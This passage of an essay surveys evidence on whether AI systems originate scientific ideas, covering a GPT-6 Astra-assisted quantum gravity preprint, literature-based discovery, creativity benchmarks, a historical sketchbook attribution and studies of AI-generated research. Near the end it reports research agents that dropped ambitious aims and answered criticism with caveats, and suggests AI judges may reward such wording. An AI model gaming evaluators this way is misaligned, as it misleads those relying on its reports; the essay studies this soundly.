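Reports differ on who had the central idea. UA.News writes that people asked for a new reaction and the system proposed removing the nitrogen, which would mean it chose its own goal within a broad request. РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* writes that the researchers gave the system that goal and asked it to find a method. Either way, the general concept was not new, since Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago had published a method for deleting nitrogen atoms in 2021.

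The main criticism came from the team itself, which reported that the AI made errors in interpreting the papers it cited. The team thinks autonomous methods need refining. A working reaction is still good evidence, because chemists can test whether the molecules form. The reaction is clearly a new capability rather than a new theory, because it didn't require chemists to change their understanding of how bonds form.

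### A quantum theory of gravity?

The most ambitious claim came on 25 November 2026. Physicists have sought a quantum theory of gravity for about a century, and finding one has become an informal test for AI. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain how would count as AGI. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

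Fourteen months later, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI also affiliated with Stanford, published a 54-page preprint called *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He is its only author, and he says he developed the calculations and proofs over several months in close collaboration with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens.

The usual way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics is to treat gravity as small ripples in a fixed space-time, much as physicists treat light. The quanta of these ripples would be gravitons. The method works at low energies, but more precise calculations give infinities that physicists can't remove.

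Chandrasekaran instead considers two events, one after the other, such as two flashes of light. Light spreads out from the first event and other light converges on the second, and the region between these two light cones is a causal diamond. Einstein's equations restrict what can happen on the diamond's boundary. Chandrasekaran first solves these restrictions using non-quantum physics, which leaves only the quantities that are free to vary. He then applies quantum mechanics to those quantities. He never has to assume a fixed background space-time.

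He reports a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons. When he expands the same answer in powers of the gravitational constant *G*, as physicists normally would, he gets an infinity. A simple integral, which is only an analogy, shows how both can be true:

∫ *G* / (*k*(1 + *Gk*)) d*k*, from *k* = 1 to infinity, equals *G* × log(1 + 1/*G*)

The answer is finite for any positive *G*. But if someone assumed that *G* was small and kept only the first term, they would integrate *G*/*k*, and that integral grows without limit. The infinity would come from the approximation, not the quantity itself. If gravity behaves this way, the old infinities are less of an obstacle than they seem.

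The preprint also derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, a measure of how many microscopic states it could be in:

*S* = *A* / 4

Here *A* is the area of the black hole's horizon in the smallest natural units. РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* reports that the preprint's correction to this formula for large black holes matches one Ashoke Sen had derived by another method. At low energies, the construction is supposed to reproduce Einstein's equations.

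These agreements are encouraging but not strong evidence. Any serious candidate has to match the accepted formulas, and a physicist who knows the answer in advance can keep adjusting the method until it produces that answer. String theory and loop quantum gravity have also produced the *A*/4 formula. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so the match with Sen's correction shows only that two calculations agree. Science 2.0 argued a few days before the preprint appeared that physics already has mathematically sophisticated candidates for quantum gravity but lacks an experiment to choose between them. The preprint offers nothing that anyone can measure yet. According to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, it also covers only empty space and relies on a step that a footnote describes as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved.

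Other physicists reacted quickly, and most were critical. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the preprint does not come close to formulating a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review it, and Claude identified more than ten problems. Woit dismissed the preprint as worthless and a publicity stunt by OpenAI. He said he had looked at thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity, none of which had been confirmed.

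Oppenheim has a rival theory. Woit's point about earlier papers is a good reason to be suspicious of this one, but it doesn't show that this one contains a mistake. But Woit had treated Craig's preprint with interest seven weeks earlier, so he evidently doesn't reject everything that physicists at OpenAI produce with Astra. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was more impressed by the quantity of work, which he thought would have taken years without AI.

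*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises the most useful criticism, which is technical. In general relativity, the laws don't depend on how anyone labels places and times. Chandrasekaran takes this requirement as an axiom, but he doesn't prove that any consistent quantum theory satisfies all his axioms together. Without such a proof, there may be no theory that his results describe. Someone could likewise assume that there is a largest whole number and derive many of its properties, even though no such number exists. The critic adds that Chandrasekaran's method of solving the restrictions before applying quantum mechanics may not lead to a unique quantum theory.

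As of late November, nobody had settled these objections, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed. Lean can't settle the matter either, because it can't check whether nature obeys the axioms. For now, the preprint is a proposal for a theory with an important part missing.

It is also doubtful that Astra came up with the proposal. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) describes an October talk in which Chandrasekaran explained how he had worked with AI on a different paper. He said the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while AI agents develop calculations, try alternatives and check arguments. If he worked the same way on gravity, the idea of starting from light cones was probably his, in which case the preprint would fail Altman's test even if all its equations were correct.

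### Who should get the credit?

These papers assign credit differently. Six people at Anthropic signed the ART preprint, although its title attributes the discovery to autonomous agents. Chandrasekaran signed alone and thanked OpenAI for the computing power. Craig wrote that Astra was "essential to this result". None of these researchers could easily have listed a model as an author, since leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science* forbid it because an author must be able to take responsibility for the work.

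That rule makes sense for assigning responsibility, because somebody has to answer questions about a paper and correct its mistakes. Chandrasekaran has to deal with Oppenheim's objections, whoever wrote the equations. But the list of authors then doesn't show what the model contributed, which is the evidence that matters for judging whether AI can invent theories. The people describing that contribution are often not neutral. Craig, Lupsasca and Chandrasekaran all worked at OpenAI when they reported their results, and Yoon and colleagues work for the company that makes Claude.

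A record of the whole exchange would help readers more than a statement of who did what, because they could check whether the light cones first appeared in a message from Chandrasekaran or from Astra. The record would have to include the failed attempts, since a person who rejects 50 suggestions and keeps one has contributed a great deal, even if the model wrote every word of the one they kept.

Researchers could also repeat the work without some of the information people supplied, which isn't possible with human collaborators. Google could give the co-scientist Penadés's question without the 2023 paper. Molecule.one could ask Gemini for a new reaction without mentioning nitrogen. OpenAI could give Astra the problem of quantum gravity and another 400 million tokens, but none of Chandrasekaran's suggestions. If fresh copies of the model kept arriving at the same idea, it would be fair to credit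 the model, but if they never did, the idea probably depended on the person.

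## Can AI systems connect ideas from distant fields?

The AI co-scientist's phage hypothesis combined findings that had already been published. Forty years earlier, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, had shown that a careful reader can find such connections deliberately. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he proposed a treatment for a disease without doing an experiment or examining a patient.

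### Fish oil and cold fingers

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Swanson's argument has four steps:

1. Take the disease, C, and look in medical papers for what goes with it. Many patients had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that tightened too readily. These are the B terms.
2. Look for something that changes B. Papers on diet reported that fish oil, A, made blood thinner, made platelets less likely to clump and relaxed the vessels.
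3. Check whether anyone has already joined A to C. Swanson found no paper that did, and the two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other.
4. Propose the missing link, which is that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

In 1989, the doctors Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah published a trial of fish oil for Raynaud's. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, 5 of the 11 who took fish oil stopped reacting to a cold test, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. This result is encouraging, though the numbers are tiny. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not improve.

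Swanson repeated the method in 1988 with magnesium and migraine, and later helped write a program, Arrowsmith, that lists the terms that two sets of papers share. Researchers now call this kind of work literature-based discovery.

The method can only suggest a link. Aspirin lowers fever and malaria causes fever, so the same four steps would produce aspirin as a candidate treatment for malaria, which it doesn't cure. Someone has to know whether B helps cause the disease or is just a symptom.

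### Listing links and judging them

The US National Library of Medicine indexes papers under roughly 30,000 subject headings. The number of pairs among *n* headings is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

which comes to about 450 million. A person who spent one minute on each pair, without sleeping, would need about 850 years. Taking three headings at a time gives 4.5 trillion combinations.

Requiring a B term in the middle doesn't narrow this down much. If each heading appears in papers alongside 1,000 others, there are up to a million two-step routes from any disease, enough to reach all 30,000 headings many times over. A path from A to C is therefore hardly evidence that the two are related.

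A computer can list all the pairs quickly, so the hard part is choosing among them. Suppose that one pair in 100,000 deserves a clinical trial, or 4,500 in all. A judge who was right 99% of the time, about good and bad pairs alike, would accept 4,455 of the good ones and about 4.5 million bad ones. Only about one in 1,000 accepted pairs would be good, and identifying those would take laboratory work or a trial.

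### Do unusual combinations matter?

Arthur Koestler thought connections between distant fields were the source of all creativity. In *The Act of Creation* (1964) he defined bisociation as seeing one thing in two self-consistent frames of reference that people normally keep apart. One of his examples is Johannes Gutenberg, who knew how craftsmen stamped seals, then saw a wine press at work and combined the two in the printing press. By Koestler's standard the link between fish oil and Raynaud's is modest, since both halves concern the behaviour of blood. Finding it required reading two separate sets of papers, but no new way of looking at Raynaud's.

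In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues looked for signs of such combinations in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals a paper cited, they compared how often the two appeared in the same reference list with how often they would by chance. About 9% of papers that cited mostly conventional pairs but also a few very unusual ones were among the most-cited 5%. Papers with only one of those features did little better than average.

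Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in 2017 that papers citing pairs of journals that had never been cited together were more likely to become very highly cited in the long run, but recognition came late and their citation counts varied more. In 2023 Feng Shi and James Evans found that the most surprising successes typically came from scientists in one discipline publishing for readers in a distant one.

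These studies report correlations among published papers, after authors, referees and editors had already rejected most of the silly combinations. They don't show that an unfiltered list of unusual pairs would be useful. Uzzi's result also suggests that an unusual connection does best within otherwise conventional work, so a language model that produces only the connection has done only part of the work.

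### Patel's puzzle

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why language models hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had memorised a large part of what people have written. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, for example, that a drug for one condition should work on another.

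The unit distance disproof and similar results in mathematics have made this less puzzling. But AI systems still seem to have found few links between distant fields given how much they have read, and they found nearly all of them while answering someone's question.

Perhaps hardly anyone has asked chatbots to connect distant fields, since most people use them for other things. A model answering a question about migraine is unlikely to mention magnesium unless the user asks for new treatments. The enzyme search that turned up ART supports this explanation, because Anthropic's agents found an unexplained pattern when instructed to look for one. But asking takes little effort, and plenty of researchers must have asked a chatbot for an overlooked cure by now. They would have got a plausible list with no quick way to check it.

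Another reply is that people rarely connect distant fields either. Any doctor in 1985 could have read the papers on fish oil, but most doctors who knew about Raynaud's probably hadn't. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on the papers on both sides of many such links. The reply is a fair defence of the models' intelligence, but it doesn't explain why they so rarely make these connections after training on so much text.

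The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen offered a more specific explanation in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People keep thinking about old problems while they wash up or walk to work, and they sometimes have an idea when they weren't looking for one. A language model does nothing between prompts, and its parameters don't ordinarily change based on what it has just worked out. Gwern proposed a background loop in which a program picks two items from memory at random and a model looks for a connection between them. A second model judges whether the connection is interesting, and the program stores the interesting ones for use in later rounds.

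At $10 per million tokens, a model could write 1,000 tokens on each of the 450 million pairs of medical headings for $4.5 million, which a large company could now afford. Gwern's essay proposes this method but reports no experiment, and its weak point is the second model, which acts as the critic. Unless the critic were far better than the 99% judge above, the company would be left with a few thousand good ideas mixed in with several million bad ones.

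### Joining facts learned separately

The remaining reply concerns how a model stores what it learns. In an early test, reported in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that require two facts, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Even when a model could answer both halves separately, it got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining them. Models made this error less often when prompted to write out the intermediate question and answer it first.

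When a model correctly combines two real facts, it may have seen the combined answer in training. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans ruled this out in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) by inventing the facts. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on documents about fictional people. One document might state who a character had married and another where the spouse was born, and the test question asked where the character's spouse was born. When the model had to answer immediately, it did no better than chance. It usually succeeded if it could write down the spouse's name first, and it could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt.

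This is a small-scale version of Swanson's situation. One document connects A to B and another connects B to C, but training on both does not give the model the link from A to C. The model stores the two connections without combining them, more like a library than a well-read person, at least until it starts writing.

The limitation has exceptions. In a later version of the paper, models could combine an invented fact with a real one they had learned in their original training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances from an unnamed city to various known ones. No single document identified the city, but the trained models could say that it was Paris without writing out any reasoning. They were unreliable, especially the smaller one, but training evidently does sometimes combine scattered evidence.

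Boshi Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that small networks trained from scratch could learn to join two facts internally, if training continued far past the point where they had memorised their examples. This worked only for facts that had appeared in other joined examples during training, not for facts the networks had only seen alone. That limit matters for discovery because an overlooked scientific link often involves facts that nobody has yet combined with anything from the other field.

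Today's leading models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so they can get around the problem once they have the two things to connect. The replies to Patel therefore depend on each other. If a model has to write in order to connect facts, and writes only when someone prompts it, it won't make most of the links in its training data until a person asks a question that leads to them.

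### Testing models on random pairs

Schapiro and colleagues built a benchmark, KOMBINE, to measure how well models connect things when asked. They gave 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, random pairs of well-known entities from the database Wikidata. They set three tasks for each pair, one for each form of combination they distinguish.

In the association task, a model must connect two items through a chain of true statements. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through "Vincent", a song that radio stations played, Vincent van Gogh, whom the song honours, and his painting *The Starry Night*. In the analogy task, a model must find parallel chains and use them to invent something. Claude Fable 5 noted that a blue whale's skin hosts barnacles much as a mattress cover hosts dust mites, and invented an underwater drone for grooming whales, based on the vacuum cleaner.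 In the blending task, a model must describe an abstract pattern that fits both items and build a new concept on it. Given Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 described independent agents whose local signals create order without central control, and invented a "market colony".

Seventy-five people recruited online did the same tasks. The table gives the share of answers that met each task's basic requirement:

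| Task | 35 models, on average | 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| Association: every statement in the chain is true | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy: the two chains are true and parallel | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending: the abstract pattern fits both items | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The people did worse than nearly every model, but they were a general sample of adults, and scientists or artists might do better. Participants also scored zero on any item they skipped. Building a chain of true facts about two random entities favours whoever knows the most trivia, and people came closest to the models on analogy, which depends more on seeing a shared structure.

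Blending is the closest of the three to forming a new concept. The models had difficulty finding a pattern that fitted both items, but once a model had one, it described a coherent blend 97% of the time. For photosynthesis and bread, Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which describes bread well but is wrong for a leaf. Of the frontier models compared, only Claude Opus 4.6 found a pattern for this pair that the judges accepted.

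The models also tended to have similar ideas. About one in five of the 2,070 concepts they invented shared at least two properties with another model's concept for the same pair. The figure was 37% for blends and under 3% for analogies. Given opera and documentary film, Fable 5.1 invented a "testimony opera" and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash a "docu-opera", and in both the melody follows the pitch of recorded speech. Asking ten models for connections is therefore less useful than it might seem. People's answers used more everyday objects and movement and fewer famous names, so a group of people and models might produce a wider range of ideas.

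A panel of three language models did the judging, and when all three agreed, human raters agreed with them 75% of the time. That is reliable enough for rough comparisons between models, but not for trusting any single verdict. The larger limitation is that a random pair usually has no connection worth finding. The chain from radio to the Milky Way is true and surprising, but an astronomer would learn nothing from it, whereas Swanson's chain led to a treatment that doctors could try.

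The CREATE benchmark (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring the value of a link. It has 931 questions about pairs known to be connected, covering people, genes and chemical compounds, and the model has to give as many different connections as it can for each pair. A typical question is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to a partner of Kelly Piquet. One answer is that Vettel and Max Verstappen, Piquet's partner, both drove for the team Toro Rosso.

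Each link gets a score from 1 to 5 for how specific it is. A shared nationality is a weak link because it applies to millions of people, whereas very few have driven for a given Formula One team. A chain gets the score of its weakest link, or zero if any part of it is false. To reward variety, the benchmark then multiplies each chain's score by its distance from the chains already counted, and discounts later chains slightly. With a 10% discount, for example, a first chain with a score of 4 would add 4 points, a second with the same score but a distance of 0.5 would add 0.9 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.8, and a reworded copy of the first would add almost nothing.

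Scoring by the weakest link would also help with Swanson's problem. Fish oil has a link to hundreds of diseases if the link is only that "both involve blood", but to few if it must be that fish oil "thins the blood, which is too thick in these patients". Even a link that specific may involve a symptom of the disease rather than a cause.

The strongest models scored highest on CREATE, which tested systems up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but no single model found most of the strong answers. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably raise its score, which counts against the view that models only need more time to think. Telling a model to be creative helped only a little. Schapiro and colleagues object that CREATE uses pairs with known connections and does not score originality, so it partly tests recall. If so, the result is slightly worse for the models, because they left out links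 they presumably already knew.

### The 1808 sketchbook

A case from November 2026 resembles Swanson's more closely than either benchmark does. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, had spent many hours since 2022 trying to find out who drew a sketchbook held at Yale's Beinecke Library. Humphries's *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026) describes the sketchbook's 84 pages, which record a journey from Montreal to the trading post of Fort William and back in 1808. Only three of the pictures have dates.

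According to Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric*, Humphries gave GPT-6.2 Astra images of the book and mentioned two men he had wondered about, Kendall and Berczy. Both suggestions were wrong, and thousands of people had travelled that route. After 22 minutes, the model named the vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat and British army officer Humphries had never heard of.

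unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026) gives the fullest account of the route. The model used the dated pictures to rule out Kendall and Berczy. It then read the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur merchant, who noted on 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left Lachine, as Centrum.cz's *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut. Rozhodl jediný zápis* reports. The sketchbook has a drawing of the falls at what is now Ottawa dated 8 June. A volume of letters published about a century ago led on to Fort St. Joseph, and a footnote in Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis, on French nobles who fled the Revolution, revealed that Chabot had kept a travel diary.

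The model suggested that Humphries order the diary on microfilm from Cleveland State University. The diary's handwriting matched that of the sketchbook's captions, and Chabot wrote in the entry for 18 June that he had drawn Fort St. Joseph, from a view that appears in the sketchbook. This is strong evidence for the attribution to Chabot, though Yale has not formally confirmed it. Humphries also gave the task to Claude Fable 5.2, which named Chabot after about 35 minutes without finding the diary.

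In Swanson's terms, A is the sketchbook, C is Chabot, and B is the places and dates they share. The two literatures were separate. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT за 20 хвилин розгадав історичну загадку віком понад 200 років* quotes Humphries as saying that a historian of the fur trade would be unlikely to read a thesis on refugees from the French Revolution, and might not notice the footnote if they did. Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) adds that the only other trace of Chabot Humphries found was a passing remark in another trader's journal.

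The model also made the connection itself. Humphries supplied the question and two false leads, and nothing in his prompt, as Antena 3 reports it, pointed to France. The result supports the reply that models make few links because few people ask for them. It also fits the experiments on joining facts, since the model looked things up and reasoned in writing as it worked. How the model reached the answer is less certain than the answer itself, because the account comes partly from the model's own explanation afterwards.

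But it only connected records of where one man was in the summer of 1808, and the match doesn't require historians to rethink the fur trade or the French Revolution. IO+ called it an interesting development and not a scientific breakthrough, which seems right. Chabot's diary may matter more, because it is a 162-page account of the fur trade that specialists hadn't known about, but interpreting it will be a separate job.

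Humphries wrote that a person would be unlikely to repeat what the model did. He later said in an interview that people could do it, but that checking the hundreds of names in the sources would take years, according to unwire.hk. The two statements are compatible. The model had the advantage of being able to follow leads that a sensible historian would give up on, and many archival questions require this kind of search. It also had a way to check its answer, because the handwriting would either match or not, which is a clearer test than is usually available for a link between two scientific concepts.

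### Has any AI joined two theories?

In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell connected electricity and magnetism with light, which had been a separate subject. Using only electrical measurements, he calculated that a wave in the electromagnetic field would travel at about 311,000 kilometres a second. This was close to the best measurement of the speed of light at the time, about 315,000, and he concluded that light was such a wave. Physicists could then use facts about electricity to answer questions about optics, including many that Maxwell had not considered.

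The AI results in mathematics partly fit this description. OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof connects matrices with lists, but problems about both already belonged to the study of how many steps a computation needs. The unit distance disproof connects more distant fields, number theory and geometry, but so far the connection has been used in only one direction, to answer one question.

In physics, Chandrasekaran's preprint on quantum gravity is the obvious candidate for such a connection, but it is still only a proposal, and its central idea was probably his rather than an AI's. No AI system has yet joined two theories in a way that specialists in both accept.

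Mathematicians may be able to tell sooner than physicists whether an AI system has connected two distant fields. René Descartes's coordinates united algebra and geometry because they let people use algebra to study any curve with an equation, including in problems he had never seen. If geometers start using the unit distance construction on other questions about points and lines, or number theorists learn something from it about their own subject, the model will have connected the two fields as well as found a clever counterexample.

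## How original are AI research ideas beside those of scientists?

The proofs, the enzyme system and the sketchbook are successes that somebody chose to announce, so they are a poor guide to the ideas a model usually produces. In a fair comparison, people and models would propose ideas on the same problems, and experts in the field would judge them.

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran the first large comparison of AI and human research ideas in 2024. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing who had written them. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the AI ideas. Reviewers rated these about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas. According to *EscapeBench* (2024), the study found that AI ideas tend to be more novel than those of experts but slightly less feasible.

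In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an assigned idea from either a person or the model. When new reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on several. A proposal can seem original partly because nobody has yet worked out what it would involve in practice.

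Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so neither study shows what current systems can do. But the follow-up is still a good reason to be wary of comparisons that evaluate only research proposals.

### Asking the people who know the problem best

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran the largest study so far. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, mostly from sites that the common collections of training text leave out. The study then worked like this:

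1. OpenAI's o3-mini read each preprint and extracted the puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses.
2. Software compared the puzzle and background with those hypotheses, and the researchers discarded any that came too close to giving away the answer.
3. Twenty-six language models proposed hypotheses based only on the puzzle and background.
4. An author of the preprint received five of these, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The author rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt it.

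One example is the question of why small loans to a group, in which everyone is liable if one member defaults, have higher repayment rates than loans to similar individuals. The human hypothesis is that members watch each other and pressure anyone who falls behind. A model would be given the question and some facts about group lending, but not that hypothesis.

Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The scientists who took part were similar to those who didn't in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, though people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

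The scientists gave the AI ideas middling scores on average. Nobody rated the human hypotheses on the same scale, so the study can't show that scientists' ideas are more novel. It gives better evidence of how much the ideas differ from one another.

To measure this, the researchers used software that turns each hypothesis into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then treated each list as an arrow and calculated the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

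The 19 models that answered without reasoning first, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, produced hypotheses that were more alike than those of any other group. The hypotheses from the other seven, which included o3, DeepSeek R1 and two agents that searched the web, varied more and differed from those of both the non-reasoning models and the scientists. Model size alone did not explain the difference.

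Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether the reasoning models or the scientists had the wider range of ideas. The paper's title is therefore too strong, at least about a failure to diverge. That failure is clear for models that answer immediately, which today's leading models no longer do.

### Proposing that nothing is there

The title's other claim, about negation, concerns null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference. In the lending example, a null hypothesis would be that shared liability has no effect on repayment. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. Letting the models search the web didn't help much.

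Null hypotheses matter for invention because they can remove an assumption that everyone else relies on. Einstein, for example, did without the ether that Lorentz had tried to save.

Bao and colleagues blame the training text for models' weakness at proposing null hypotheses. Scientists often don't publish negative results, and journals prefer positive ones, so the text contains far more about what scientists found than about what they looked for and didn't find. The team adds that an absence is interesting only if people expected something to be there. Proposing a good null hypothesis therefore requires knowledge of what a field takes for granted, which scientists rarely write down.

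This is plausible, but the comparison may be unfair to the models. The human hypotheses came from finished preprints, and some authors may have settled on "no effect" after seeing data that the models didn't have. A puzzle about why group loans do better also implies that there is something to explain. Nobody told the models to consider null hypotheses, though that would be easy to add to a prompt. The result is decent evidence of what these models do by default, but weak evidence of what they can't do.

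### Scientists prefer ideas like their own

When deciding whether to adopt an idea, the scientists cared most about whether it was likely to be true. Among ideas rated by the same scientist, each extra point for probability went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

Scientists also preferred AI ideas that resembled their own. With quality ratings held constant, a 0.1 increase in the cosine similarity between an AI idea and the scientist's hypothesis was associated with an increase of about 0.13 in willingness to adopt the idea, roughly the same as for one extra point for novelty. Scientists thought the more similar ideas were less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true.

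This is partly reasonable, because these scientists had already tested their own hypotheses and often had evidence that a similar idea was right. But it means that a scientist's willingness to adopt an idea is a bad measure of its originality. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. A transformational idea might do badly in a survey like this, whether a person or an AI proposed it.

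Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI ideas, although they didn't rate them lower in quality. The ideas in social science got the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst where researchers disagree about the basic questions, because there is no consensus to imitate.

### When agents do the research themselves

An agent is a language model that can run programs, search the web and work through many steps without waiting for a person. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could turn a research question into a good paper. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, both under submission to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the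 model and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission:

| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both were clear rejections, but originality was not the main problem. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary, adds that the reviewers found the proposals impressive. But the agents abandoned their proposals after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model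 budget unspent.

The agents also responded poorly to criticism. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, whereas a human researcher with six days and a failing project might have started again.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written versions. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model or agent software.

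A larger experiment gave agents more freedom. From August to November 2026, 35 laboratories, some with links to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich, ran more than 900 agents on a shared platform, alphaXiv. People chose the general topics, models and budgets. The agents came up with hypotheses, ran computational experiments and wrote 936 papers. They also exchanged nearly 9,500 messages and withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong. One laboratory started a journal with agents as its authors, editors and reviewers.

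Two AI judges then compared 202 of the papers with recent human preprints, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports the average scores out of 10:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

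The agents tended to pick familiar topics and make small changes to existing tests. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the difference in novelty more strongly, reporting that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts than people. A large gap may not show up in average scores if judges give nearly every paper about 7.

Si and his colleagues had found the opposite about novelty, but they compared proposals on topics that people had set. On alphaXiv, the judges compared finished papers, and the agents had chosen their own questions within a broad area. The agents may have fallen behind in choosing their questions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people did.

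The alphaXiv report had not been peer reviewed. According to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and nobody fully verified their accounts. If scientists steered the agents towards better ideas without reporting it, the agents' own ideas were less novel than the scores suggest.

### How reliable are the judges?

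The two experiments with agents gave conflicting results on rigour. The human authors in the smaller study thought the agents had chosen their data badly and drawn conclusions that didn't follow, while the AI judges on alphaXiv rated the agents as more rigorous than people. The experiments used different agents, tasks and judges. An AI judge may give credit for careful wording, in which case an agent that responds to every criticism with another caveat would score well without doing better research.

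Bao and colleagues compared the ratings of three AI models with those of their scientists, using the same instructions and rating scale. The best model's ratings had a correlation of no more than 0.35 with the scientists', accounting for about an eighth of the variation. The models gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle of the scale. When asked which of two ideas was more novel, they agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

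None of those three was a 2026 model, and the alphaXiv judges were given whole papers, which are easier to assess than a one-sentence hypothesis. Still, a 0.4-point gap in novelty scores from two AI judges is weak evidence.

Human judges disagree with each other too. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed only 61% of the time.

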